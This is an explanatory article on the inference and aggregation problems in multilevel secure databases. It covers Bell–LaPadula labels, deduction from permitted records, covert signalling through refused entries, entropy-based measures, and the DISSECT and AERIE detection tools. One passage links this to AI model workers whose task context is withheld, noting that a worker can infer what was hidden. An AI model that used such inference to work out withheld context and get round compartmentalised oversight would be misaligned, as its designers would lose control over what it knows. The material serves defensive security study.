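# The inference and aggregation problem in multilevel secure databases, and what it implies for isolated model workers

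## What are the inference and aggregation problems?

In a multilevel secure database, records have secrecy labels and users see only what their clearance covers. Two people with different clearances can run the same query and get different answers. In the 1980s the United States Department of Defense set standards for secure computer systems, and the Air Force sponsored research on databases that could meet them.

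The inference problem is that users can work out a secret fact from records they are allowed to read. The aggregation problem is that a collection of records can be more secret than any single record in it. The researchers soon ran into both problems, which had little to do with passwords or faulty software.

### Labels, clearances and tables

The label on a piece of data gives its classification, and a user's clearance limits what that user may read. In the American system, the levels run from Unclassified through Confidential and Secret to Top Secret. A label can also name compartments, which are restricted subject areas such as cryptography. Denning, Akl and colleagues (1987), in *Views for Multilevel Database Security*, call the combination of level and compartments an access class and write L1 ≥ L2 when class L1 "dominates" class L2. A clearance dominates a label if its level is at least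 as high and it includes every compartment the label names. For some pairs of classes, therefore, neither dominates the other. For example, a user with a Top Secret clearance that lacks the cryptography compartment may not read a Secret document in that compartment.

A user may read an item only if the user's clearance dominates the item's label. Security engineers call this rule "no read-up", or the simple security property. It is half of the Bell–LaPadula model, which David Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed at the MITRE Corporation in the 1970s. The lecture slides *Multilevel Security (MLS)* (2021) call the other half "no write-down", which means that nobody working at one level may write into an object at a lower level. A program that handles secrets therefore cannot copy them into an unclassified file. Both rules control how stored data moves, but they don't restrict what a reader can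 conclude from it.

Two levels are enough for most purposes. High and Low stand for any two levels where a Low user may not read High data.

Most of the research assumes a relational database, which keeps its data in tables. Each row of a table is a record and each column is an attribute, such as a name or a weight. One attribute, or a small group of them, serves as the key, whose value identifies exactly one record. A record may also hold the key of a record in another table (a foreign key), and a query can join the two tables by matching those values. Designers can put a label on a whole table, a column, a record or a single value. They can also label the names of tables and columns, because a reader who sees a column headed "target platform" learns that the projects have target platforms, even if the reader can't see any of the entries.

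### The Acme Technology Company

*NCSC Technical Report* 005 is a 1996 survey by Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues, published by the National Computer Security Center (NCSC), the government body behind the American standards for trusted computer products. It explains the inference and aggregation problems using an imaginary firm, the Acme Technology Company, which does research and contract work for government agencies and commercial companies. Acme's database covers employees, their education, research projects, the clients who sponsor those projects, and the "critical technologies" that some projects use.

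Low users at Acme may see the clients and the projects, but not which client sponsors which project, because that information is High. An ordinary design would store the client's number in each project record as a foreign key, so anyone who could read the record could also see the sponsor. Acme's designers leave out this key and create a third table, Client-Project, that holds only the pairings. Every record in that table is labeled High, and so is the table's description. Records of projects that use a critical technology are also labeled High, as an exception to the general rule that Low users may see projects.

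With made-up values, three of Acme's records might look like this:

| Table | Record | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Client | C4, Eastmere Port Authority | Low |
| Project | P12, underwater microphones | Low |
| Client-Project | C4, P12 | High |

The company can't simply label everything High, because staff need the data for their jobs, high clearances cost money, and the company has to deal with outside organisations whose business is mostly unclassified. Ashby and colleagues treat these operational requirements as equal in importance to secrecy, and point out that the requirements often conflict. The inference problem exists largely because some data has to stay Low for the organisation to work at all.

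### Disclosure, inference and aggregation

Suppose a Low user runs a query and the system returns the third record. This is direct disclosure, because the system has shown classified information to someone who lacks the clearance for it. The cause could be a wrong label, a badly designed table or a software fault, and in principle someone can find and correct the error.

Now suppose the system works perfectly and the Low user reads the other two records. A port might want underwater microphones, and Eastmere is the only port on the client list, so the user concludes that Eastmere is the sponsor. This is inference. Ashby and colleagues distinguish it from direct disclosure because the user has to deduce the information and is often less than fully confident in it. The user could be wrong about Eastmere, but an adversary may still find a probable answer useful.

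Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist who worked on the problem from the early 1980s, put the definition in terms of sets. For any one user, divide the data into a set VISIBLE, which the user may read, and a set INVISIBLE, which the user may not. Let KNOWN be everything that the user in fact knows, whether from earlier queries or from elsewhere. There is an inference problem when

INVISIBLE ∩ KNOWN ≠ ∅,

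that is, when the user knows at least one thing on the wrong side of the line. Access control draws the line between the first two sets. It has only a partial grip on KNOWN, since it can hold back answers but cannot stop the user from thinking about the answers already given or from reading a newspaper.

Some inferences are certain. Denning and colleagues describe a database of cargo flights in which one table gives the weight of each kind of item and another gives the number of those items on board. The total weight of each item on a flight is Top Secret. If the unit weight and the quantity are only Secret, a user with a Secret clearance can multiply them to get the total. For example, 25 crates at 40 kilograms each weigh 1,000 kilograms. Raising the classification of just one factor while lowering that of the total doesn't help, because the user can divide the total by the other factor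 to find the one that was raised. No two of the three numbers can safely be classified lower than the third. This holds whether the database stores the total or leaves users to compute it.

Aggregation occurs when someone explicitly considers a collection of items to be more highly classified than the items themselves, according to a definition that Ashby and colleagues take from Teresa Lunt, a researcher at SRI International. In data association, the collection is a pair of unlike things. For example, an employee's name and a salary figure can each be open while the link between them is secret, and the same is true of Acme's clients and projects. In cardinal aggregation, the collection consists of many items of one kind, such as the entries in an intelligence agency's telephone book.

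Researchers never quite agreed on the vocabulary. In a workshop paper that Burns (1993) collected in *Research Directions in Database Security IV*, Sushil Jajodia of George Mason University reserves "aggregation" for large collections. He treats data association as a separate problem because he considers the exact pairing sensitive, not the two lists taken together. He also classes both as inference problems.

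Ashby and colleagues distinguish the two problems differently, and their version is more useful for deciding what to do. They argue that inference is a vulnerability, which exists whenever users can deduce something the organisation meant to protect, whether or not anybody has noticed. An aggregation rule is a policy, which organisations often adopt because they fear an inference. Acme, for example, wants to hide the identity of its critical technologies. One employee's degree and major reveal little, so those records are open. The degrees and majors of the whole staff might reveal what the company is working on, so Acme protects its technologies indirectly by classifying the full collection higher than the individual records.

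Restricting access to a collection has its own weakness, because users who are allowed to read each record individually may be able to assemble the whole collection one record at a time. Data association rules differ because the pairing itself is secret, and the rule exists to prevent its direct disclosure. Acme can fully enforce such a rule by restricting access to the Client-Project table, but the Low user who has a list of clients and knows about ports can still guess the sponsor.

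### Why a more trustworthy product does not help

The Defense Department's Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria graded computer systems from D, the lowest class, through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1, the highest. At B1 a system must enforce labels on all users, regardless of what a file's owner wants. The classes above B1 require increasing assurance that the enforcement works, and A1 requires verified protection. Ashby and colleagues state that A1 and B1 databases are nonetheless equally effective, "or ineffective", against leaks by inference.

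No security mechanism fails in this kind of leak. In the port example, the system checked the user's clearance, compared it with two Low labels and correctly released two Low records. A more rigorously verified system would have made the same comparison and released the same records. The leak comes from what the records mean and how they relate to each other, which the labels do not encode.

Inference differs from a covert channel, which is a hidden signalling path out of High. A malicious High program might, for instance, fill and empty a shared disk in a pattern that a Low accomplice can observe. Jajodia's paper in Burns notes that such a channel needs an active agent at each end and a code between them, whereas an inference needs only the reader at Low. The higher evaluation classes address covert channels but offer no protection against inference. Ashby and colleagues add that the inference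 succeeds even if the High fact was never in the database, so deleting the fact does not prevent it.

New inferences can also arise from honest work, as when an employee adds a correct Low record that, combined with older records, allows a deduction that was impossible before. For these reasons the NCSC's evaluation standards contained no requirement on inference or aggregation. Ashby and colleagues place the responsibility on the people who build and approve each application, since they know what the data means.

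### The closed-world assumption

To search a database for possible inferences, an analyst has to assume something about what users already know. Many researchers, including Denning, adopted the closed-world assumption, under which users know only what the database holds, and both the premises and the conclusion of a deduction are in the database. Jajodia, in Burns's collection, explains that they did so because nobody can determine precisely what a user knows, and the assumption at least makes the problem manageable.

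It leaves a good deal out. Ashby and colleagues list eleven kinds of information that can feed an inference, and the first seven fit inside the closed world. They include table and column names, the constraints that values must satisfy, the stored values themselves, statistics computed from them, and the fact that a record is missing or has recently changed. The other four lie outside it:

- the meaning of the data, where people in the field understand it but nobody has stored it
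- specialist knowledge of the organisation's work
- common knowledge
- common sense

Ashby and colleagues expect a real adversary to draw heavily on these four, so they consider the closed-world assumption unrealistic. In the Acme example, no table records that ports have a use for underwater microphones, so under the assumption nobody could get from the two Low records to the sponsor. Thomas Garvey, Teresa Lunt and Mark Stickel of SRI, writing in the same collection as Jajodia, judged that most inference channels (routes from Low data to a High fact) depend on this sort of knowledge, which an ordinary user would already have.

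The assumption is still useful because a closed-world search can find inferences that depend only on the database's contents, such as the cargo calculation. A database that fails this search is unsafe against any user who can do arithmetic. Passing shows only that it is safe against users with no outside knowledge, and all users have some.

### Outline history

The study of inference began with statistical databases, which release totals and averages while hiding the individual records behind them. In *An Evolution of Views*, Denning (1992) recalls that she had worked on this problem for several years at Purdue University when Marv Schaefer invited her to help steer the Air Force's 1982 summer study on multilevel data management at Woods Hole. She wanted to see whether her earlier work would apply there. A study group that she led with Peter Neumann concluded that research was worthwhile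 and that many problems were open. The main period of work on inference in multilevel databases followed in the late 1980s. Matthew Morgenstern at SRI wrote the definition of inference that later writers quote, Thomas Hinke at TRW worked on detecting inferences and aggregates automatically, and Lunt published a paper in 1989 on the "facts and fallacies" of the subject. In April 1991 an Air Force official told a workshop that the Woods Hole agenda was nearly complete and that a prototype database called SeaView was due soon, but at the same workshop Jajodia described inference as an open question. The NCSC survey of 1996 collected partial remedies and reported no general one.

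The same question arises when someone divides a task among AI models. A model worker is one call to an AI model that receives a single piece of a larger task. Its hidden context is whatever the designer withholds from it, which may be the whole task, its purpose, its owner or its stakes. Some designs rely on the worker not knowing these things. Withholding them prevents direct disclosure, but the worker still has its piece of the task and everything it learned in training, which is far more outside knowledge than any database user ever had.

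## How can permitted records reveal a classified fact?

To deduce a High fact from Low records, a user needs something that connects the two. Sometimes the connection is a rule of the organisation, such as a pay scale. It can also come from other Low records, or from how the database responds when someone tries to change it.

### A visible value that fixes a hidden one

Suppose a company pays everyone of the same rank the same salary. Database theorists call such a rule a functional dependency and write it RANK → SALARY. More generally, X → Y holds in a table when any two records with the same X also have the same Y. Su and Ozsoyoglu (1991), in *Controlling FD and MVD Inferences in Multilevel Relational Database Systems*, describe a company that labels ranks Secret and salaries Top Secret. A user with a Secret clearance can look up a colleague's rank and work out the salary from it.

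The user also has to know which salary goes with which rank, because knowing only that a pay scale exists reveals no figures. Su and Ozsoyoglu point out that every employee already knows part of the scale. Someone of rank 4 who earns 52,000 knows what everyone else of rank 4 earns. If one employee from each rank colluded, they could reconstruct the whole scale.

In another of their examples, a university labels course grades Secret and grade-point averages Top Secret. Anyone who can read all of a student's grades can compute the average, but hiding one grade prevents the exact calculation. Su and Ozsoyoglu generalize this by requiring every dependency to have at least one attribute on the left with a label at least as high as the labels on the right. They prove that if every dependency on the designer's list meets this condition, the further dependencies that follow from the list are safe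 too. This saves a lot of work, since a short list can imply exponentially many dependencies. However, the condition only prevents users from inferring exact values. A user who can read nine of ten equally weighted grades on a four-point scale can still narrow the average to a range of 0.4 points.

The same paper treats a looser rule, the multivalued dependency, in which one value fixes a set of others. Suppose every warship on a mission carries the same weapons, and one mission has three ships and three types of weapon. The table has nine records, one for each pairing of ship and weapon. If three of them are classified above a user's clearance, the user can infer them from the other six, as long as those six include every ship and every weapon.

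These checks work only on rules that somebody has written down. *Lower Level Inference Control in Statistical Database Systems* (Lipton and Wong, 1984) addresses dependencies that an expert user knows and the security manager does not. In its example, a manager wants to release as much of a personnel file as possible while hiding salaries. Statistics from similar populations show that an employee's car is a strong guide to salary, while occupation, the more obvious concern, is a weak one. The manager therefore has to hide the car.

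Hiding a value can also reveal it. In the same file, dwelling type is confidential and single people nearly always live in apartments, so the manager blanks out every "single" in the marital status column. Users know that the possible entries are single, married, divorced and widowed. They see only the last three, so they conclude that many of the blanks stand for "single". Lipton and Wong propose also blanking out the least common of the remaining entries, which leaves two possibilities for each blank.

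### A second path between two items

At the Acme Technology Company, the link between a client and a project is classified High. Suppose a Low staff list names the engineer on each project, and a Low travel log lists the clients each engineer visits. A user looks up project P12, finds the engineer, Lind, and sees that Lind's only trips are to client C4. The user can then infer that P12 is for C4 without opening the Client-Project table.

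Ashby and colleagues call this a secondary path, a term from Leonard Binns. Two attributes are connected by more than one route, and the routes have different classifications. The designer of a large database probably doesn't know every way its tables connect. Thomas Hinke proposed drawing the database as a graph, with items as nodes and relationships as links, and looking for alternative routes between the ends of each protected link. Several later tools that search for channels are based on this idea. Ashby and colleagues note that Hinke's approach finds simple chains, where A leads to B and B leads to C, but misses more complex inferences.

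How much a path reveals depends on how many alternatives remain at each step. If Lind visits six clients, the user has six candidates. If a second engineer on P12 visits five clients and only C4 appears on both lists, the user again has only one candidate.

Some paths have a link outside the database. In the collection edited by Burns, Thomas Garvey, Teresa Lunt and Mark Stickel of SRI describe a database that tries to keep each person's salary secret by splitting the information into three tables:

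| Table | Columns | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | employee number, name, address | Unclassified |
| Salaries | salary number, salary, start date | Unclassified |
| Employee-Salary | employee number, salary number | Secret |

This design works without the start date, because no Unclassified column appears in both of the first two tables. Adding the start date to the Salaries table seems harmless but can reveal whose salary a record holds, because colleagues often know when a person joined. If Mora started on 3 June and only one salary record has that date, the record is Mora's. The designer could have avoided the leak by putting start dates in the Employees table.

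Whether the path leads to one person depends on the stored values as well as the database's design. A start date identifies an employee in a firm that hires one person a month, but not in a firm that hires two hundred graduates every September. *Inference Detection in Database Systems*, a summary of research at the University of California, Davis, criticises existing detection methods for concentrating on functional dependencies in the design when users can exploit the data as well.

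### A refused entry

Suppose a department may spend at most 10 million in total, and some of its projects are High. The Low projects add up to 7 million. A clerk with Low clearance enters a new project for 1 million, and the database refuses it because the total would exceed the limit. The clerk can infer that hidden spending on High projects exceeds 2 million, since 7 plus 1 plus the hidden amount must be more than 10. If the database then accepts an entry of 0.5 million, hidden spending is at most 2.5 million. The clerk can delete that entry and try 0.75 million, which the database will refuse only if hidden spending exceeds 2.25 million. Each further entry chosen this way halves the remaining range, until the figure is as precise as the clerk wants.

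Keys can also reveal that a classified record exists. Suppose a Low user tries to add a record for flight 117 and the database refuses because a flight 117 already exists. The user can't see that record, so they can infer that it must be High. Lunt's workshop summary in Burns describes refusing such an entry as an inference channel.

Queries can also reveal classified facts. In the same collection, Sushil Jajodia describes an Unclassified table of employees and their projects, alongside a Secret table of projects and their types. An Unclassified user asks for the names of employees whose project appears in both tables. The answer contains only Unclassified employee names, but it reveals whose projects are in the Secret table. Lipton and Wong add subtler clues, such as response times, accounting statistics, the wording of error messages and the point at which a sequence of commands fails.

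These leaks differ from the ones involving ranks and start dates. An inference in Ashby and colleagues' sense would work even if the High fact were not in the database. The clerk's deduction doesn't meet this definition, because the system would have accepted the entry if the High projects had been missing from the database. By refusing it, the system in effect sent a signal from High to Low. A malicious High program could send messages this way, by raising and lowering the hidden spending total while a Low accomplice submits test entries.

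A limit can also support an inference in the strict sense. Jajodia gives the example of a database with an Unclassified number A, a Secret number B, and a published rule that A + B must be less than 20. A user who reads that A is 15 knows that B is below 5. The user needs only the rule and the value of A, which are both Low, and doesn't have to submit an entry to see whether the database refuses it.

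Sowerbutts and Cordingley, whose work Ashby and colleagues summarise, count signalling as a kind of inference. They call inference static when the user reasons from permitted facts and knowledge of the database, and dynamic when the user also exploits the database's operations. Separating signalling from inference is more useful for finding a remedy, because engineers can stop a database from checking Low entries against High data, though this reduces accuracy, but they can't stop a user from subtracting 15 from 20.

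### How much the user has to add

Garvey, Lunt and Stickel classify channels by how strongly the Low data supports the High fact. In a deductive (or logical) channel, the Low data is enough to prove the High fact formally. The cargo database has such a channel if it stores the unit weights, the quantities and the rule for multiplying them.

In an abductive channel, the proof is incomplete, but the user can complete it with an assumption. Abduction means explaining a conclusion by looking for assumptions from which it would follow. The salary database has an abductive channel because the proof is complete if the user knows Mora's start date.

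A probabilistic channel exists when a user can infer the High fact with more than an acceptable degree of belief. The SRI paper's example is a military flight with a secret destination. The aircraft's range, load and departure airfield are all Low. Together they rule out many destinations, and facts about which airfields can handle that type of aircraft rule out more. The user may never narrow the list to a single airfield, but even a short list could be useful to an enemy.

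The abductive class matters most for detection because it gives an analyst a way to deal with outside knowledge without listing everything that users know. SRI had a program called an abductive theorem prover, which the paper proposes to use as follows. The analyst gives it a High fact as the statement to prove. The prover works backward through its rules until it reaches Low data or statements that it can't prove, and it treats the latter as assumptions. It may not assume anything that is itself a High fact. In the salary example, it ends with these conditions:

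- the user knows the employee's name
- the user knows the employee's start date
- few employee records have that name
- few salary records have that date

The security manager then judges how likely Low users are to know these things. All four are plausible here, so the design isn't secure.

The analyst can assign a penalty to each assumption and each proof step. A high penalty on assumptions leads the prover to select long arguments from stored data, and an infinite penalty restricts it to deductive channels. Long proofs receive higher penalties because they demand more work from the user and so are considered less likely. The prover produces a list of conditions under which a secret would leak, which is more informative than a pass or fail result. But it can work backward only through the rules it has been given, and a manager who underestimates the users will allow a real leak.

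People also reach conclusions in ways that don't fit easily into a proof. Ashby and colleagues list analogy, rules of thumb and generalising from examples, among others. For example, a user might guess Acme's sponsor from the sponsor of a similar project last year.

### Searching from the facts or from the secret

Matthew Morgenstern, also at SRI, described two directions in which an analyst can search for channels. The forward search starts from a set of known items, which he called the core. The analyst adds everything a user could infer from the core, then everything that follows from those additions, until nothing new appears. Morgenstern called the result the core's sphere of influence. If the core is the Low data and its sphere of influence includes a High fact, the database has a channel.

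The backward search starts from a secret and collects all the information that helps someone infer it. At Acme, the analyst could start from "C4 sponsors P12" and work back to the engineer's travel records and the list of clients. The analyst then looks for contributing data whose label doesn't dominate the secret's label, which includes data in a different compartment as well as data at a lower level.

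A forward search can find a leak that nobody suspected, but it spends most of its time on harmless conclusions. A backward search concentrates on the secrets that matter and identifies the Low items the designer should reconsider, but someone has to name those secrets first. In both cases, the analyst needs a way to decide when a partial clue counts as an inference. Otherwise almost everything would lie within the sphere of influence, since most facts make some other fact slightly more or less likely.

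### Measuring a partial inference

Dorothy Denning and Morgenstern proposed a measure based on information theory. It uses entropy, written H(y), which is the amount of uncertainty about an unknown y. If y has possible values with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

H(y) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

Entropy is measured in bits. When all the values are equally likely, it equals the number of yes-or-no questions needed to find the right one by repeatedly halving the possibilities. Eight equally likely airfields give an entropy of 3 bits, because 8 = 2³. A value the user already knows has an entropy of 0.

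Let Hx(y) be the uncertainty about y that remains once the user knows x. The measure is the share of the original uncertainty that x removes:

INFER(x → y) = (H(y) − Hx(y)) / H(y).

INFER is 0 if x reveals nothing about y and 1 if x reveals y completely. Suppose a flight has eight equally likely destinations, and the Low data on its range and load always narrows them to two. Uncertainty about the destination falls from 3 bits to 1, so INFER = (3 − 1) / 3, or about 0.67. If knowledge of the runways then rules out one of the two, the remaining uncertainty, Hx(y), falls to 0 and INFER rises to 1.

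Under this measure, inference is a matter of degree. An organisation could, for example, tolerate a score of 0.1 for a flight's destination but not 0.67. Morgenstern used the same idea to limit the sphere of influence to statements whose uncertainty falls by more than a chosen threshold.

Ashby and colleagues report that Denning and Morgenstern acknowledged two serious defects. One is that Hx(y) is difficult or impossible to determine. To calculate it, the analyst needs the probability of each possible value of the secret, given the Low data and whatever else the user knows. The flight example assumes these probabilities, but a real analyst would have to estimate them for thousands of secrets. Garvey, Lunt and Stickel judged Morgenstern's approach appealing in theory but impractical. They preferred evidential reasoning, in which an analyst can assign belief to a whole set of airfields without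 dividing it among them. This avoids inventing probabilities, but someone must still estimate how likely users are to know each missing fact.

The measure's other defect is that it ignores how much work an inference takes. Denning and Morgenstern's example is an encrypted message. With few exceptions, someone who has the encrypted text could recover the original by trying every possible key. In principle no uncertainty remains, so Hx(y) = 0 and INFER = 1, the same score as for a secret that anyone can read directly from a list. (An online copy of Ashby and colleagues' survey has Hx(y) = 1 here, which contradicts the definition of a complete inference.) In practice, trying every key could take too long to be feasible. Lipton and Wong handle this case by exempting the manager from hiding any more data if the work required to make the inference grows exponentially. SRI's charge for each step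 of a proof serves a similar purpose.

Another problem is that Hx(y), in standard information theory, is an average over all the values x might take, so it can hide a case where x reveals y completely. Suppose only one of the eight airfields is in the Arctic, and a Low field shows whether a flight carries cold-weather equipment. Flights to the other seven airfields don't carry it, which leaves seven possible destinations, or 2.81 bits of uncertainty. Flights to the Arctic do, which leaves no uncertainty. The average over the eight destinations is 2.46 bits and INFER is only 0.18, even though the user can identify the destination of every Arctic flight.

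### What a search can establish

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer gave a more abstract definition that does not specify how the user reasons. For an access class L, let E(L) be the set of all responses that a user at L may receive. E(L) is inferentially closed if it already contains everything a user can infer from it. An inference problem exists when E(L) is not closed, because a user can then infer something outside the set from responses within it.

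To check for closure, an analyst must decide whether a fact follows from a given set of facts. According to Ashby and colleagues, Goguen and Meseguer observed that for most systems of inference worth considering, this question is at best semidecidable. A program could generate every possible proof in order of length and check whether each one ends in the secret. It will eventually find such a proof if one exists, but it may run forever if none does. An analyst can therefore confirm that a database leaks, but a month of searching without finding a proof doesn't show that the database is safe.

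How hard it is to determine whether permitted records imply a classified fact depends on the logic used. Garvey, Lunt and Stickel consider propositional logic adequate for most databases. It deals with a fixed set of statements that are each true or false, so an analyst could in principle always answer the question by testing every combination. The number of combinations grows quickly, though, and 30 statements already have more than a billion. Systems that contain general rules, such as "every ship on a mission carries the same weapons", may need first-order logic, which can make statements about all objects of a kind. In first-order logic the question is undecidable, meaning that no program can answer it correctly in every case.

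Bhavani Thuraisingham, then at Honeywell, used first-order logic to define a security violation in *Security Checking in Relational Database Management Systems Augmented with Inference Engines* (1987). Under her definition, a user may read an item only if the user's clearance is high enough and the item, combined with everything the user has already read or learned elsewhere, reveals nothing above that clearance. A violation has occurred when a statement with a higher label follows logically from the user's information. The definition is clear and covers outside knowledge, but because the rules may be any first-order statements, no program can check every case in advance.

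Real databases are finite, and designers can restrict the rules they consider, as Su and Ozsoyoglu did, so that a check always finishes. This makes undecidability a smaller obstacle than the need to list every premise a user might reason from. Thuraisingham's system has to store real-world information as formulas, but users know much more than security staff could write down. Even a perfect theorem prover would miss an inference that depends on a fact not among its premises. Ashby and colleagues therefore give outside knowledge and human reasoning, rather than the limits of computation, as the reason no general solution is possible.

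### Marks's proposed guarantee

In a 1994 argument that Ashby and colleagues summarise, Marks tried to get around the missing premises. He considers a chain of reasoning that starts from Low data in the database, passes through outside facts, and reaches High data that is also in the database. The system lacks the outside facts, but it has both ends of the chain. Marks argues that a valid chain must leave a pattern in the stored data called a material implication, which means that whenever the Low description fits, the High one fits too. If the database contains no such implication, he concludes, no chain of reasoning connects the two, "using outside knowledge or not".

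For exact rules, the argument is sound. Suppose a user believes that everyone at Acme with a degree in acoustics works on a secret project called Heron. If the database includes one acoustics graduate who doesn't work on Heron, the rule is false. The user then can't validly infer from the degree alone that someone works on Heron, whatever the user has read elsewhere. The analyst can establish this without knowing anything about the user, which no other method here allows.

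The guarantee does not cover probable inferences. If 19 of 20 acoustics graduates work on Heron, the one exception means that an acoustics degree does not imply Heron, but a user who guesses "Heron" for any of the graduates will be right 95 percent of the time. INFER measures such inferences, as Lipton and Wong's link between cars and salaries shows. Suppose half of 100 employees are on high pay, including 45 of the 50 who drive expensive cars and 5 of the 50 who drive cheap ones. Neither kind of car implies a pay group, so the database passes Marks's test. But knowing an employee's car reduces the user's uncertainty about their pay group from 1 bit to 0.47, and INFER is 0.53.

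Hale, Threet and Shenoi, also covered in Ashby and colleagues' survey, tried to handle such cases with imprecise functional dependencies, such as the rule that engineers have starting salaries of about 40,000. The database administrator specifies which approximate inferences are acceptable, and the method looks for chains of inference that reveal something more precise. This covers rough rules that Marks's test would ignore, but the administrator has to decide how imprecise an inference must be to be acceptable.

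Marks's test misses even some certain inferences. Suppose employees of rank 4 earn 52,000, or 58,000 if they live in the capital, and the database doesn't record where anyone lives. The stored data then shows two salaries for rank 4, so rank doesn't imply salary. A user who knows the pay rules and that Mora lives in the capital can still deduce that Mora earns exactly 58,000. This deduction combines a Low fact, Mora's rank, with an outside fact, where Mora lives, whereas Marks's reasoning holds only if everything in the chain follows from the Low fact. The claim about outside knowledge is therefore too strong, because it holds for general rules that a user brings to the data but not for extra information about the person or project in question.

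Errors can also make the test give the wrong result. One mistyped salary creates an exception to the pay scale, so the implication no longer holds in the database, even though the real scale still applies to every other employee.

The test also raises false alarms, because an implication in the data may be a coincidence. Marks recognised this and treated the absence of an implication as sufficient for safety but not necessary. Coincidences are more common when fewer records match. If Acme has only one employee with a philosophy degree, and that person works on Heron, then a philosophy degree "implies" Heron in the stored data, though no sensible user would infer one from the other.

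## Can a database be designed so that nothing secret can be inferred?

A designer who knows about an inference channel can usually close it by raising the label on some of the Low data it passes through. Doing this for a whole database is much harder. Every raised label takes data away from people who use it, and the designer can only close channels that someone has found.

### The Basic Security Principle

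In 1988 Catherine Meadows, a computer security researcher, proposed that a data item's label should dominate the labels of all the data that affect it. Ashby and colleagues call this rule the Basic Security Principle. If a High fact can affect a Low item, anyone who reads the Low item may learn something about the High fact.

At Acme, the engineer Lind visits client C4 because C4 sponsors Lind's project, P12. The sponsorship is High and affects the travel log, so the principle requires the log to be High as well. A Low user can then still look up P12 and find Lind's name, but can't see where Lind goes.

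"Affect" has to cover more than causation here. Ashby and colleagues apply the principle to any data connected by a rule that users know. For example, if salaries are High and employees know the pay scale, ranks must be High too.

The principle describes a safe database but doesn't include a method for finding everything that affects an item. Ashby and colleagues say it is hard to follow in practice because the number of possible inferences can be very large and nobody can anticipate all of them.

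### What Low users lose

Acme could close the channel through Lind by raising the classification of either the travel log or the staff list. If it raises the travel log, the Low clerks who reimburse travel expenses can't do their jobs. If it raises the staff list, Low employees can't find out whom to ask about a project. The company would raise whichever table its Low staff need less.

Raising the travel log to High can also create more channels to close, because anything that reveals its contents, such as a Low file of hotel bookings, becomes a channel. Donald Marks of the National Security Agency raised a related objection in the workshop papers *Research Directions in Database Security VI* (ed. Notargiacomo, 1995). When officials first classify a fact, they check that people can't easily derive it from unclassified sources. Nobody has made that check for data that a designer raises later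 to close a channel. Lind's trips, for example, might be listed in a public conference program.

Some facts can't be raised. Ashby and colleagues note that data may already be public knowledge, or that law or national policy may require its release. If the law requires Eastmere Port Authority to publish its payments to contractors, anyone can read that it paid Acme for acoustic work, even if Acme labels its own copy High. The designer then has to raise something else on the path, such as the description of P12, even if Low staff need it more.

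When a channel depends on a rule, the designer can sometimes classify the rule instead of the data. In the earlier example, a published rule requires A + B to be less than 20, where A is Low and B is High. Classifying A as High closes the channel, but Low users lose access to A. If the designer instead makes the rule High and stops checking Low entries against it, Low users keep A, but one of them might enter 18 when B is 4, leaving the database with values that break the rule. If users already know the rule, as with a pay scale, classifying it achieves nothing, and all the data it connects must have the same label.

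### Why the cheapest safe labeling is hard to find

A designer can easily close every known inference channel by raising the classification of all the data involved, if it doesn't matter how much access Low users lose. Closing them all while taking as little as possible from Low users is much harder. Ashby and colleagues report a proof by Su that this second problem is NP-complete.

Suppose salary is High and three pairs of Low attributes each determine it:

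- job title and office
- job title and start year
- office and parking permit

At least one attribute in each pair must become High. Raising job title and office closes all three channels. A designer who first raises start year and parking permit closes only the last two, and has to raise a third attribute to close the first. Anyone can find the best answer for three pairs by trial and error, but 40 attributes have more than a trillion combinations, and raising one attribute may require raising others that determine it.

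A problem is NP-complete if a proposed solution is quick to check, and a fast method for solving the problem would also yield fast methods for thousands of others that have no known fast method. Here, it is easy to check whether a labeling closes every listed channel and raises no more than ten attributes, but no known method can always determine quickly whether such a labeling exists.

This result concerns the worst case. Small databases may still be easy to label, and a designer can accept a safe labeling that raises the classification of a few more attributes than necessary. The result also assumes a complete list of dependencies. If the list were incomplete, even an optimal labeling for it would leave the database unsafe.

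### DISSECT

DISSECT, the Database Inference System Security Tool, was SRI International's attempt to automate finding inference channels and choosing which data to classify at a higher level to close them. Thomas Garvey, Teresa Lunt, Xiaolei Qian and Mark Stickel described it, while it was still in development, in the 1992 database security proceedings of the International Federation for Information Processing (IFIP).

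DISSECT takes the database's design (its tables, columns, keys and labels) as input, but not the stored records. It represents the design as a graph and searches for two routes with different labels between the same pair of tables. At Acme, the Client-Project table gives a High route from projects to clients. Suppose each project record also has the number of its lead engineer, and each engineer's record has the number of the client that engineer looks after. A Low user can follow these two foreign keys from the project to the client. DISSECT would report the High and Low routes as a possible channel.

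Users can also join columns the designer never meant them to join. Garvey's later summary in Notargiacomo gives the example of home and office telephone numbers. If some values appear in both columns, a user can match records on them. DISSECT therefore lets the designer give each column a type, such as "telephone number", and treats columns with overlapping types as possible links. The designer can also declare "near keys", which identify a record almost as well as its real key does.

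For each channel, the tool produces a set of label changes that would close it. The designer can assign a weight to raising each attribute's label, and DISSECT looks for the changes with the lowest total weight that close the chosen channels. By 1996 SRI had finished the project, and Ashby and colleagues reported that the prototype could find these kinds of channel and choose optimal upgrades to remove them, so the tool was useful even though the problem is NP-complete.

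In the SRI team's own example, one Unclassified table gives each flight's number, departure time and destination, and another gives each flight number's mission type. The secret is which mission goes with which departure and destination. A user can find it by joining the tables on the flight number, so the designer raises the mission table to Secret. But a third table, still Unclassified, lists each flight's cargo, and someone who knows about military flights may be able to guess the mission from the cargo. No key connects cargo to mission, so DISSECT can find this channel only if the designer tells it that cargo can predict mission.

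The SRI team planned to have the tool prompt the designer for such connections, but going through every pair of attributes would take too long. If the designer doesn't declare any types for two columns, DISSECT treats them as not overlapping, so it can miss a channel if the designer forgets a declaration. It can also raise false alarms, since two routes between projects and clients may represent different relationships. For example, an engineer might look after one client while working on a project for another. The designer has to decide whether the Low route reveals the High fact.

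DISSECT also misses channels that depend on the records themselves. If the flight and mission tables are sorted in the same order, a user can match the tenth flight with the tenth mission. Even if the orders differ, a user who checks both tables every day may see one new flight and one new mission appear together. The SRI team suggested keeping new flights Secret until there were enough of them to hide the match. They expected to find many of the most serious channels, but not all of them.

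### AERIE and Merlin

Unlike DISSECT, which starts from the database's design, AERIE starts from the secrets. Thomas Hinke and Harry Delugach developed AERIE, short for "Activities, Entities and Relationships' Inference Effects", at the University of Alabama in Huntsville. Their paper in the IFIP proceedings describes a security officer giving the tool a list of targets that nobody should be able to infer. A target can be a thing, an activity, a relationship or a rule, such as how a credit card company decides which charges to approve.

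The planned tool would also have a description of the database and separate stores of common and specialist knowledge. It would work backward from each target, looking for facts in these sources that together lead to it.

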